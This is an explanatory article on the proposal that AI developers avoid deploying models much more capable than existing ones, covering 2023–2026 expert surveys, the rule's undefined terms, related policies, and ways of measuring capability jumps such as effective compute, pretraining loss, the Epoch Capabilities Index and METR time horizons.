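# Avoiding the deployment of AI models far more capable than existing ones

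## The recommendation and what it leaves undefined

Avoiding capability jumps is a recommendation that companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) not deploy models much more capable than existing ones. A capability jump is the difference in capability between a new model and some baseline of existing models. The recommendation limits only the size of each jump, so a company could in principle deploy models of any capability if it reached them in small steps.

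The wording comes from 2023, when researchers led from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, presented the idea to experts as one of fifty steps that leading developers might take. The reasoning is that people who test, use, regulate or attack AI systems learn mostly from models they have already encountered, so a slightly stronger model will probably surprise them less than a far stronger one. People dispute whether that is true, and whether a company with rivals could realistically act on it. Both disputes depend on what the recommendation covers, and the fifteen-word version the experts read leaves much of that undefined.

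### How developers make and release a model

A present-day AI model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of numbers called weights to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the weights in stages. In the pretraining stage, a program feeds the network enormous amounts of text and makes it predict each fragment from the ones before. The network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the program adjusts the weights to make the actual next fragment slightly more probable. If the network gave that fragment probability p, its loss on the fragment is −log p. The pretraining loss is the average of this loss over text the network has not seen, and lower is better.

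Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then refine it with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and a person, another model or an automatic check scores each attempt. The training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Programming and mathematics suit this method well because a computer can run the code or check the answer. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international scientific review, capability improvements increasingly come from this refinement.

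A model's capability can keep rising after its weights are fixed. Developers can let it reason at length before it answers, or have it make many attempts and keep the best, both of which use more computation each time the model runs. They can also connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a program that keeps it working on one task for hours.

Before release, developers and outside testers measure what the model can do, including dangerous things, and try to provoke it into misbehaving. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, runs such tests on chemistry and biology, cyber security, and the skills a model would need to act on its own. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the models it tested in 2023 could do cyber tasks at the level of an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and in 2025 models began to complete tasks that usually require at least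 ten years' experience. Each result applies to one version of a model with one set of tools.

Deployment means making a model available for use. A developer can offer the model to the public through an app or through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model on the developer's own computers. It can also limit access to selected outsiders, or publish the weights, after which anyone can run and alter the model and nobody can recall it. Use by the developer's own staff and systems is called internal deployment. Developers put filters and monitoring around deployed models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how they combine safeguards in training, at deployment and afterwards, so that one failure does less harm.

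The recommendation bears on deployment alone. A company that follows it may still pretrain, refine and test a model far beyond anything in use.

### What experts thought of it in 2023

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts to rate fifty statements about what "AGI labs" should do. They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and AGI labs as organisations with the stated goal of building it, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They also counted Microsoft and Meta as AGI labs. The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023. Of the 92 experts they invited, 51 responded, from developers, universities, think tanks and non-profit organisations.

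One of the statements was that these companies "should not deploy models that are much more capable than any existing models". It was among twenty that respondents could skip, and 37 people answered it. The table compares their answers with those on two related statements that everyone had to answer. One was that developers should only gradually increase the computation used in their largest training runs. The other was that they should deploy powerful models in stages, beginning with few users and applications. The means are on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and exclude "don't know" answers.

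| Statement | Strongly disagree | Somewhat disagree | Neither | Somewhat agree | Strongly agree | Don't know | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid capability jumps | 2 | 4 | 6 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Gradual scaling | 2 | 0 | 6 | 21 | 20 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Staged deployment | 2 | 0 | 2 | 22 | 25 | 0 | 1.3 |

A majority of respondents (21 of 37) agreed that developers should avoid deploying models far more capable than existing ones, but support was weak compared with the survey's other statements. The average statement scored 1.39, and only the statement that labs should notify each other before deploying powerful models scored lower than this one. Disagreement was 16.2%, the highest for any of the fifty statements.

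That last figure calls for some caution, because 16.2% of 37 is six people. Two other statements, on open-sourcing powerful models and on treating updates like new models, each had seven opponents, but out of 51 answers. The variance is more informative. It was 1.36 for the statement on capability jumps, higher than for any other item, so these experts were divided over it rather than merely lukewarm.

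Of the 51 respondents, 41 backed increasing training computation only gradually. Much of the reason for doing so also applies to released capability, since more training computation is one of the main ways to make a model more capable. The gap in support between the two recommendations therefore seems odd at first. Wording may account for some of it. "Only gradually" leaves developers a lot of discretion over the pace, whereas "should not deploy" flatly prohibits selling something the company has already paid to build. Staged deployment is easier still to accept, because the developer eventually releases whatever it has made.

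This is guesswork, because nobody asked the respondents for their reasons. An expert who thought the rule too weak because it doesn't restrict training could give the same answer as one who thought it would let a less careful rival take over the market. The opposition does not seem to have come mainly from the companies that the rule would restrain. Respondents who worked for developers gave the rule a mean score of 0.9, compared with 0.4 for everyone else. Developers' staff were less supportive than the others of pausing development when dangerous capabilities are found, with means of 1.4 and 1.9. Neither difference was statistically significant. Only 25 of the 51 respondents worked for developers, and some of them may have skipped the question, which was optional.

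Schuett and colleagues add that they suspect the abstract phrasing of their statements raised agreement with all of them. They also warn that they set no date, so some respondents may have pictured a rule for the present and others a rule for when AGI is close. The timing hardly matters for a practice like commissioning outside tests, which a developer could sensibly do at either time, but it matters a lot for a limit on jumps in capability. A large step up from the chatbots of spring 2023 raises different worries from a large step up from a system near human level, and the same person could reasonably accept the first and refuse the second.

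The answers also date from 2023. By AISI's measurements, models in late 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on software tasks that take a person an hour, and their success rate has since passed 40%. It is not known what the same experts would say about these later models.

### Whether later surveys asked again

The idea came up once more in a pilot for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). Before a workshop in California in June 2024, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues had fifteen people rate 37 measures, including "preventing capability jumps". They specified, as the 2023 statement had not, that developers should raise training computation only incrementally, for example by no more than three times at each step. The measure was neither among the five rated best nor among the five rated worst.

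The researchers then refined the list to 27 measures and put those to 76 experts. They merged several items from the pilot, combining chief risk officers, board committees and internal audits into a single measure on governance, for example. The new list kept deployment in stages but did not include preventing jumps in capability, so the 76 experts could not accept or reject that measure. However, their free-text suggestions included a required lag between training a model and releasing it, which would serve part of the same purpose by giving people time.

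By then interest had moved to thresholds, meaning fixed points at which a developer must take additional measures. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how 166 experts responded in autumn 2024 to a questionnaire with 98 statements. None of the statements is about how much more capable a new model is than existing ones. The closest proposes basing thresholds for training computation on the amounts used to train existing models. A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gathered the judgements of 272 experts on which risks matter most and who is responsible for them, but not on rules for releasing models.

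The direct evidence of expert opinion from these surveys consists of 37 answers from 2023 and 15 ratings from 2024. The 2023 survey doesn't show that experts today want such a rule, but the item's disappearance doesn't mean that experts rejected it either.

### Four terms left open

Suppose for the moment that one number, C, could express how capable a model is. The recommendation then has a simple form. A developer to whom it applies may deploy a new model m only if

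C(m) − C(b) ≤ d

where b is the most capable model in the baseline and d is the largest step allowed. Reading capability off a single scale is a considerable problem in itself. But even with a perfect scale, someone would have to settle which developers the rule covers, what "deploy" means, which models belong in the baseline, and how large d is. The 2023 statement settles none of these.

It is unclear, first, which developers the recommendation covers. The survey defines AGI labs by their stated goal, then adds two companies because their research is similar. A company could leave that group by describing its goal differently, and a firm that further trains a published model may have no such goal at all. If the baseline is the best model available from anyone, the rule in practice restrains only the one or two leading developers and anyone able to overtake them in a single step. A developer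 in fifth place could improve a great deal before coming near the limit, even though the rule is addressed to it too.

The word "deploy" can be read in more than one way. In ordinary speech, a company deploys a model when customers can use it. But in the 2023 survey, 28 of the 36 people who responded to a separate statement agreed that labs should treat internal deployments, such as using a model to write code, similarly to external ones. It is therefore unclear whether they read "should not deploy" as covering use by a company's own engineers. Some cases also fall between deployed and not deployed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* recounts that Anthropic voluntarily withheld its model Mythos in 2026, and that on 12 June the US government suspended access by any foreign national to two models the company had already released, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. After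 such an order, a model is deployed for some people and not for others. A company in another country would have to decide whether a model that nobody there may use still counts as an existing model.

The choice of baseline probably matters most. "Any existing models" could mean the best model open to the public, the best model anywhere, including unreleased ones, or the best model the same developer has released before. Developers already face a similar choice when they estimate marginal risk, the extra risk a new model adds to what existed without it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI systems, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. With the second kind of baseline, each new model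 may appear to add little risk because earlier models have already raised the baseline.

Under a limit on jumps, each release becomes the baseline for the next, so if each jump can be as large as d, n releases can raise capability by as much as n × d. Supporters can answer that this is intended, since the aim is to make each step manageable, not to stop progress. A fixed baseline would cap capability. But this answer depends on what happens between releases, and the 2023 statement sets no minimum interval, so two permitted releases a week apart would have almost the same effect as one forbidden release.

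The recommendation gave no number for "much more" in 2023. The tripling of computation in the 2024 pilot was an attempt to supply one, though it limits the computation that goes into a model rather than its resulting capabilities. Without a figure, or at least someone with the authority to judge, a developer can nearly always describe its next model as a moderate improvement, and may well believe it.

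### Three cases

Invented numbers make it easier to see how much these choices matter. Suppose the best public model scores 80 and the largest permitted step is 10.

Suppose the best public model scores 80, and the leading developer and its closest rival each have an unreleased model that scores 100. Releasing the leader's model would be a jump of 20 over public models, which would break the rule, but no jump at all if the rival's unreleased model counts. There is a case for counting it, since the capability already exists and holding back one of the two models does not remove it. But the leader usually cannot verify what its rival has, and each company would gain from believing the other to be far ahead. A worse problem is that if unreleased models count, so do the leader's own. The leader could build models that score 90, 100 and then 110, show them to nobody, and release the last as a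 modest advance on its predecessor, so the rule would not restrain anyone. The best publicly available model is the sensible default baseline because it is the only one outsiders can check.

The default still has a drawback. The leader may release a model at 90, which immediately raises the baseline to 90, so the rival may release its model at 100 the next day. Unless the rule also sets how long everyone must wait, the company that takes the first careful step allows its competitor to make the more impressive launch.

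Suppose a trailing developer's last model scored 50 and its new one scores 80, level with the best on the market. Compared with public models, the jump is zero, so the developer may release it. This seems right for society at large, since users, criminals and defenders have all had time with models at that level. But compared with the developer's own last model, the jump is 30. Its staff have never run a system that strong, and its filters and monitoring were good enough for a much weaker one. The baseline should be the best public models if the concern is that the world needs time to adjust, but the developer's previous model if the concern is that a developer may lose control of its own product. A cautious version of the rule could require a developer to pass both comparisons, though this would make it harder for newcomers to compete.

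Some developers already use reasoning that would permit the follower's release. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes safety frameworks that allow a company to lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a model with similar capabilities and weaker protection, on the grounds that the company then adds little to an existing danger. GovAI is wary of the practice, partly because increases in risk could go unnoticed and accumulate over time. The follower's release raises the same concern. Its model is no more capable than the leader's, but the release adds another supplier, perhaps one that publishes its weights where the leader offered only an API.

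In the last case, nobody releases a new model. A model that has been public for a year, and scored 80 at release, now scores 100 because its developer has given it better tools and lets it compute for longer on each request. Whether the rule covers this jump of 20 depends on what "model" means. The rule doesn't apply if a model is only its weights, which haven't changed, but if a model is the whole system, including its tools and the computation it may use, the developer has just deployed something much more capable than anything before it. The 2023 survey included the statement that labs should treat significant updates similarly to new models, and of 51 respondents, 41 agreed and seven disagreed. But its example of an update was further training, which changes the weights.

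The wider reading, which covers the whole system, comes closer to the purpose of the rule, because people have to cope with what a system does, however it was made. But outsiders also build tools around public models, and the developer's promises do not bind them. If their tools raise the old model from 80 to 95, the baseline rises without any decision by the developer, and a new model at 105 becomes permissible. To know how large a jump a new model will cause, the developer would also have to test it with tools that do not exist yet.

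### Rules of other kinds

Several other rules for AI developers resemble a limit on jumps in capability but differ from it in practice. People sometimes treat support for one as support for another.

Capability thresholds are the most widely used kind of rule. A developer names a fixed level of dangerous ability, such as real help in making a biological weapon, and commits to stricter safeguards once a model reaches it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The threshold is the same however large a step the model takes to reach it. If it is set at 85, a move from 84 to 86 triggers the stricter safeguards, but a move from 40 to 80 does not. A developer whose model passes a threshold may usually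 go ahead once it has the right safeguards, whereas a plain limit on jumps rules out a large step whatever the safeguards. A developer could adopt both rules without contradiction.

Staged release controls how many people can use a model and how freely, but it doesn't make the jump in capability any smaller. In the version that Uuk and colleagues asked their experts about, a developer starts with a few users and applications, then widens access through an API as monitoring makes it more confident, and must do this before publishing any weights. This limits the damage that a large jump can do in its first weeks, and it may be the best option for a company that already has a much stronger model.

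A compute cap forbids training runs above a certain amount of computation, whatever the resulting model can do. One respondent to the 2023 survey suggested something similar, that labs should consider caps on model size. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations of training computation, above which the law treats a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk, but developers may cross it and take on duties when they do. A cap is easier to check than a limit on jumps, and it applies earlier, before the model exists. But it limits the total computation used in training rather than the size of each jump, and it misses gains that come from better methods or from more computation when the model is used.

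*Coordinated Pausing* examines a scheme in which developers jointly halt work when one frontier developer's tests reveal sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. The discovery triggers the halt, regardless of how large the jump in capability was. A limit on jumps, by contrast, applies to every release, even if testers have found nothing wrong with the model, and it lets research and training continue. The experts surveyed in 2023 supported pausing in response to demonstrated danger considerably more strongly than avoiding jumps, with a mean of 1.6 for pausing.

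Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement on it was feasible. The speed of growth is the size of each jump in capability multiplied by how often jumps come, and a limit on jumps controls only their size. A developer that released a model 5 points stronger every month would stay within a limit of 10 points per jump, but its models would be 60 points stronger after a year.

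## How the size of a capability jump is measured

To follow the rule, a company would need a specific unit for C and a specific figure for d. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early attempt at a definition. It listed safety standards that the most capable models might need in future, including one to avoid large jumps in the capabilities of models that developers train and deploy. It suggested defining a large jump as a multiple of the computing power used to train the most compute-intensive model "known to be safe" at the time, adjusted for better algorithms.

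This is stricter than the statement in the survey because it covers training as well as deployment, and its baseline excludes even a widely used model if nobody has shown it to be safe. Developers can also apply it before the new model exists. Most other measures give a figure only after training, when the company has already built a model it may not be allowed to deploy.

### Multiples of training computation

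Researchers now call the adjusted quantity effective compute. If a training run uses F operations, and each of them achieves as much as A operations would have achieved with some older reference method, the effective compute is

E = F × A

and a limit on jumps takes the form E(new) ≤ k × E(baseline), where k is the largest multiple allowed. Suppose the baseline model took 2 × 10^25 operations with the reference method, so A = 1. The developer now plans a run of 4 × 10^25 operations, with methods that need only a third as much computation to reach the same result, so A = 3. Computation has merely doubled, but effective compute is six times the baseline, and a limit of k = 4 would forbid the run.

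The developer has to plan F in advance anyway to reserve the chips. It can estimate A by training pairs of small models, one with the old methods and one with the new, and comparing how much computation each needs to reach the same loss.

Developers soon wrote such multiples into their safety policies, though as triggers for testing rather than limits. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests of dangerous capabilities at every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, set the multiple at two, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for six. A company that passed its multiple had to test the model and could carry on if the results were acceptable. All three companies have since rewritten these policies, so the old figures are a poor guide to current practice.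 Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026, which is based on the speed of progress rather than the size of a step. Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects capability growth twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause.

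The weak point of effective compute is A, the multiplier for algorithmic efficiency. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a company that repeats last year's training run with this year's methods increases effective compute sixfold without adding chips, which a fourfold limit would forbid. The limit is stricter still when the baseline must be a model "known to be safe". Anderljung and colleagues propose monitoring a model whose risk assessment is inconclusive for, say, twelve months before anyone could class it as posing no severe risk. If the baseline model has to pass the same test, it will often be at least a year old, and better methods alone will have pushed a new model past the limit.

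Dropping A and counting raw operations would be worse, because capability can increase while raw computation does not. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California and New York use the same number in their laws to decide which models count as frontier models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news account of the article, Kaplan also thinks that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. The figure adjusted by A, however, depends on an estimate that only the developer has the data to make.

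### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures the result of the first stage of training rather than the inputs to it. Researchers often express it as perplexity. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 0.904 gives a perplexity of about 2.5. The model's average uncertainty about the next fragment of text is then equivalent to a choice between two or three equally likely fragments.

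Developers rarely share their models' pretraining losses. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published them for thirteen models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured all thirteen on the same held-out text from its own codebase. They calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Within two weeks, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied by publishing his company's figures.

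A developer can forecast a large model's loss from smaller training runs and measure it once pretraining ends, before reinforcement learning and well before release. The measured loss is therefore the earliest direct evidence of what a training run has produced. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be. But no one knows which particular abilities correspond to a given loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's chart.

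Loss is also a poor way to compare models from different companies. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.237 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, yet the research group Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the two had roughly equal general capability. The companies averaged over different text, and they may also have used different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into the fragments a model predicts. Longer fragments are harder to predict, so two equally skilled models can have different losses per fragment on the same page. Mowshowitz mentions a worry that OpenAI's own series does not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and notes that OpenAI admits its set of held-out text is small.

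Loss can therefore show how far a developer has moved beyond its own last model, but not how far it is ahead of a rival's public model, which is the comparison the default baseline requires. Companies could largely fix this by agreeing on a common text and measuring loss per character. Even then, loss would not reflect anything a developer does to the model after pretraining. Assessing how much difference that work makes requires a measure of the finished model.

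### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The usual measure of a finished model is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions or tasks. Each benchmark distinguishes well between models only within a limited range of capability. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 on which random guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%. Progress then slowed to a point or two a year, and because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, no model can score much above 93% by answering correctly. The same improvement in a model can therefore raise its score a lot in the middle of the range and very little near the ends.

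The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale, so that harder ones can take over as the old ones fill up. Epoch AI builds it with a method that Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They borrowed it from item response theory, the statistics behind many modern school and intelligence tests. For a model m and a benchmark b, the method assumes that

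score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of the model and D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark. The slope α_b describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% and one two units above scores 88%.

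A computer estimates C, D and α, which are not observed directly, by searching for the combination of values that best reproduces models' actual scores. No model has to be tested on every benchmark, as long as enough models have some benchmarks in common.

The fit does not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability C and every difficulty D changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving every α. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the difference between those two models. If capability rises by Δ points, the formula implies that s / (1 − s), where s is the score on a benchmark, grows by a factor of e^(αΔ), however difficult the benchmark is. When αΔ is 1, a score of 50% rises to 73%, but a score of 95% rises only to 98%.

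A model has no ECI score until it has been built and tested on some benchmarks. Developers can calculate the score before release, and so can outsiders who get access early enough. Each score is an imprecise estimate. In Epoch AI's table for the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 has 152.0 points, with a confidence interval from 149.0 to 157.0, and Gemini 3 Pro has 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A two-point gap between successive leaders could easily be noise. However, if both models were tested on the same benchmarks, the intervals probably overstate the uncertainty about the gap, because an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty affects both scores.

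Kaplan used such scores, taken from Anthropic's own version of the index, to show how far loss and capability can diverge. According to the online reference page *Epoch AI*, that version draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. The table lists Kaplan's scores for four OpenAI models, as 机器之心 reports them, beside Epoch AI's public scores.

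| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's version of the index | Epoch AI's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal loss, but their scores on Anthropic's version of the index differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning, which came after the loss was set. The public index ranks the models in the same order, and its confidence intervals for o3 and GPT-4.5 do not overlap, so this mismatch between loss and scores does not depend on Anthropic's choice of benchmarks.

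The pattern extends beyond those four models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet share a loss of 0.279, but Kaplan gives them scores of 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. The public index rose from 125.8 to 152.0 over the same period, so an inspector who tracked only loss would have seen little of OpenAI's progress.

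Loss can also overstate a gain in capability. In August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 175.8, below the 177.4 of Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, although the internal model had the lower loss (0.238 against 0.243). A fall in loss is good evidence that the base model has improved, but how much better the finished model will be also depends on the training that follows.

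### Converting points into months

Five points on the ECI mean little to most people, so it helps to ask how long the field normally takes to gain them. If the best score rises by r points a year, a jump of Δ points is worth

12 × Δ / r

months of trend progress. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is a good case to try this on. Epoch AI (November 2026), in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, gave it a score of 174. The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so the jump was worth 12 × 5 / 14, or a little over four months.

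Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), included a much more dramatic-looking result on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort. To a freelancer competing for that work, a model that can do about twice as many of the jobs would seem a bigger jump than "four months of progress" suggests.

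The formula behind the ECI partly reconciles the two results. The ratio of score to shortfall is 0.27 at 21% and 0.70 at 41.3%, a 2.6-fold increase. That is about one unit on the logistic curve, the same distance as from 50% to 73%, so a score in the lower part of the curve can double with a fairly ordinary rise in capability. The benchmark's history can be used to convert this distance roughly into ECI points. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5% and the best ECI score was about 150. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, the ratio had grown about tenfold and the ECI had gained 19 points. At that rate, the freelance result for Fable 5.2 corresponds to a jump of about eight points rather than five, or nearly seven months rather than four. This is weak evidence because it rests on three results from different agents, but it suggests that the ECI captured part of the jump in freelance work and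 understated its size.

The size of the jump in months also depends on the scale and the baseline. On Anthropic's version of the index, Fable 5.2 has 179.4 points, two more than Opus 5.5. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, uses a trend of 29 points a year for that version, so two points equal about 25 days. But Opus 5.5 also scored about 21% on the freelance projects, so the doubling was just as large relative to a model that the index places less than a month behind Fable 5.2.

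A limit expressed in months would also loosen as progress sped up, unless it used the trend from a fixed period in the past. If the trend is 14 points a year, a six-month limit allows a jump of 7 points. If progress speeds up to 28 points a year, the same limit allows a jump of 14.

### Time horizons

METR expresses capability in hours of human work instead of points. As the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes it, researchers first record how long skilled people take over each of a large set of tasks. They then have the model attempt the same tasks and estimate how its chance of success falls as the human time grows. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. In the standard version the curve is again logistic,

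P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, a jump from horizon h₁ to horizon h₂ equals 3.6 × log₂(h₂ / h₁) months of progress. If the best earlier model had managed ten hours, a model at 27 hours would be about five months ahead of it. As with the ECI, the jump can be measured only after training, and measuring it before release requires the developer to run the tests or let others run them.

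METR takes the average time of the people who succeeded at a task and treats this human time as exact, though some tasks had few successful attempts or none. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the calculation and found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current doubling time, that equals more than four months of progress. But such an error shifts all models' horizons by the same factor, so the ratio between two horizons stays the same. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. Errors in the human times are therefore less of a problem for a limit on jumps, which needs only the ratio, than for a capability threshold set at a fixed number of hours. One untested possibility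 is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

However, two jumps that multiply the time horizon by the same factor may not be equal gains in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI grows in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. The usual assumption held fairly well outside that range, so the problem affects comparisons with older models more than comparisons between current ones.

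Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google released for tasks inside their companies. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If those factors stayed constant, they would cancel out, as the errors in human times do. Naam argues that they are growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. If so, a measured doubling corresponds to less than a doubling in practice.

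Part of the difference probably comes from tasks whose results a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that progress has sped up mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. METR's latest update includes tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the evaluations models designed for them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A jump in time horizon mainly reflects better performance on checkable work, and judgement may not have improved as much.

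### Tests of particular dangerous abilities

None of these measures directly shows whether a model has become more dangerous. A model could gain ten points on the ECI from better programming without becoming more useful to someone trying to make a pathogen, or become much more useful to them with a gain of only two points. Developers therefore also test specific abilities. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes one of the more realistic methods. Novices simulate the main steps of an attack, such as making a biological weapon, some with access to the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the uplift from the model.

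To measure a jump, testers would need a third group that uses the best existing model. Suppose 10% of novices succeed unaided, 20% with the existing model and 50% with the new one. The new model's uplift is then 40 percentage points, but the jump over the existing model is 30. Without the third group, testers can learn how dangerous the new model is, which is enough to apply a capability threshold, but not how much of that danger is new.

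Such tests can't begin until the model exists, and those with human participants take time to organise, so a company in a hurry may have only partial results before release. Even if one group fails to get dangerous help from the model, a more skilful group might succeed.

A more basic difficulty is that a test can't measure ability beyond the level needed to pass it. Failing is evidence that a model's ability is below that level, but once a model passes, the test no longer sets an upper bound. If the old model barely passes and the new one passes easily, the test records no jump. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that we are closer to having no tests that can set such a bound than most people realise, while developers still justify deployment partly by citing upper bounds on risk. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy similarly warned, in a call for research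 on capability tests, that they were not on track for the role that safety policies give them. For a limit on jumps, this failure is worse than ordinary measurement error because the largest jumps are the most likely to exceed what the tests can measure.

### Whether the intervals mean anything

On any general scale, the rule C(m) − C(b) ≤ d assumes that a step of a given size is the same amount of capability wherever it occurs, just as a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at 10 degrees as at 30. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. If the essay is right, there may be no definite answer to whether one jump was larger than another.

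The essay traces the intervals between ECI scores to the choice of σ, the logistic curve. This curve is a convention, and others could fit the data about as well while spacing the models differently. The choice matters little for the broad picture, because the index correlates at about 0.97 with a plain ranking of the models. A deeper problem is that the index assumes every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, the scores only rank the models by capability. People also design benchmarks to separate the models of their day, so a change in how they do this can look like a change in the models.

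Going from benchmarks to general capability is a further step. The essay compares it with football, where running speed has good units and faster players tend to be better, but nobody can measure footballing ability in metres per second. The apparent size of a jump also depends heavily on the choice of scale. If capability were proportional to time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all the progress that led up to Opus 4.5. The same progress looks like a fairly straight line on the ECI.

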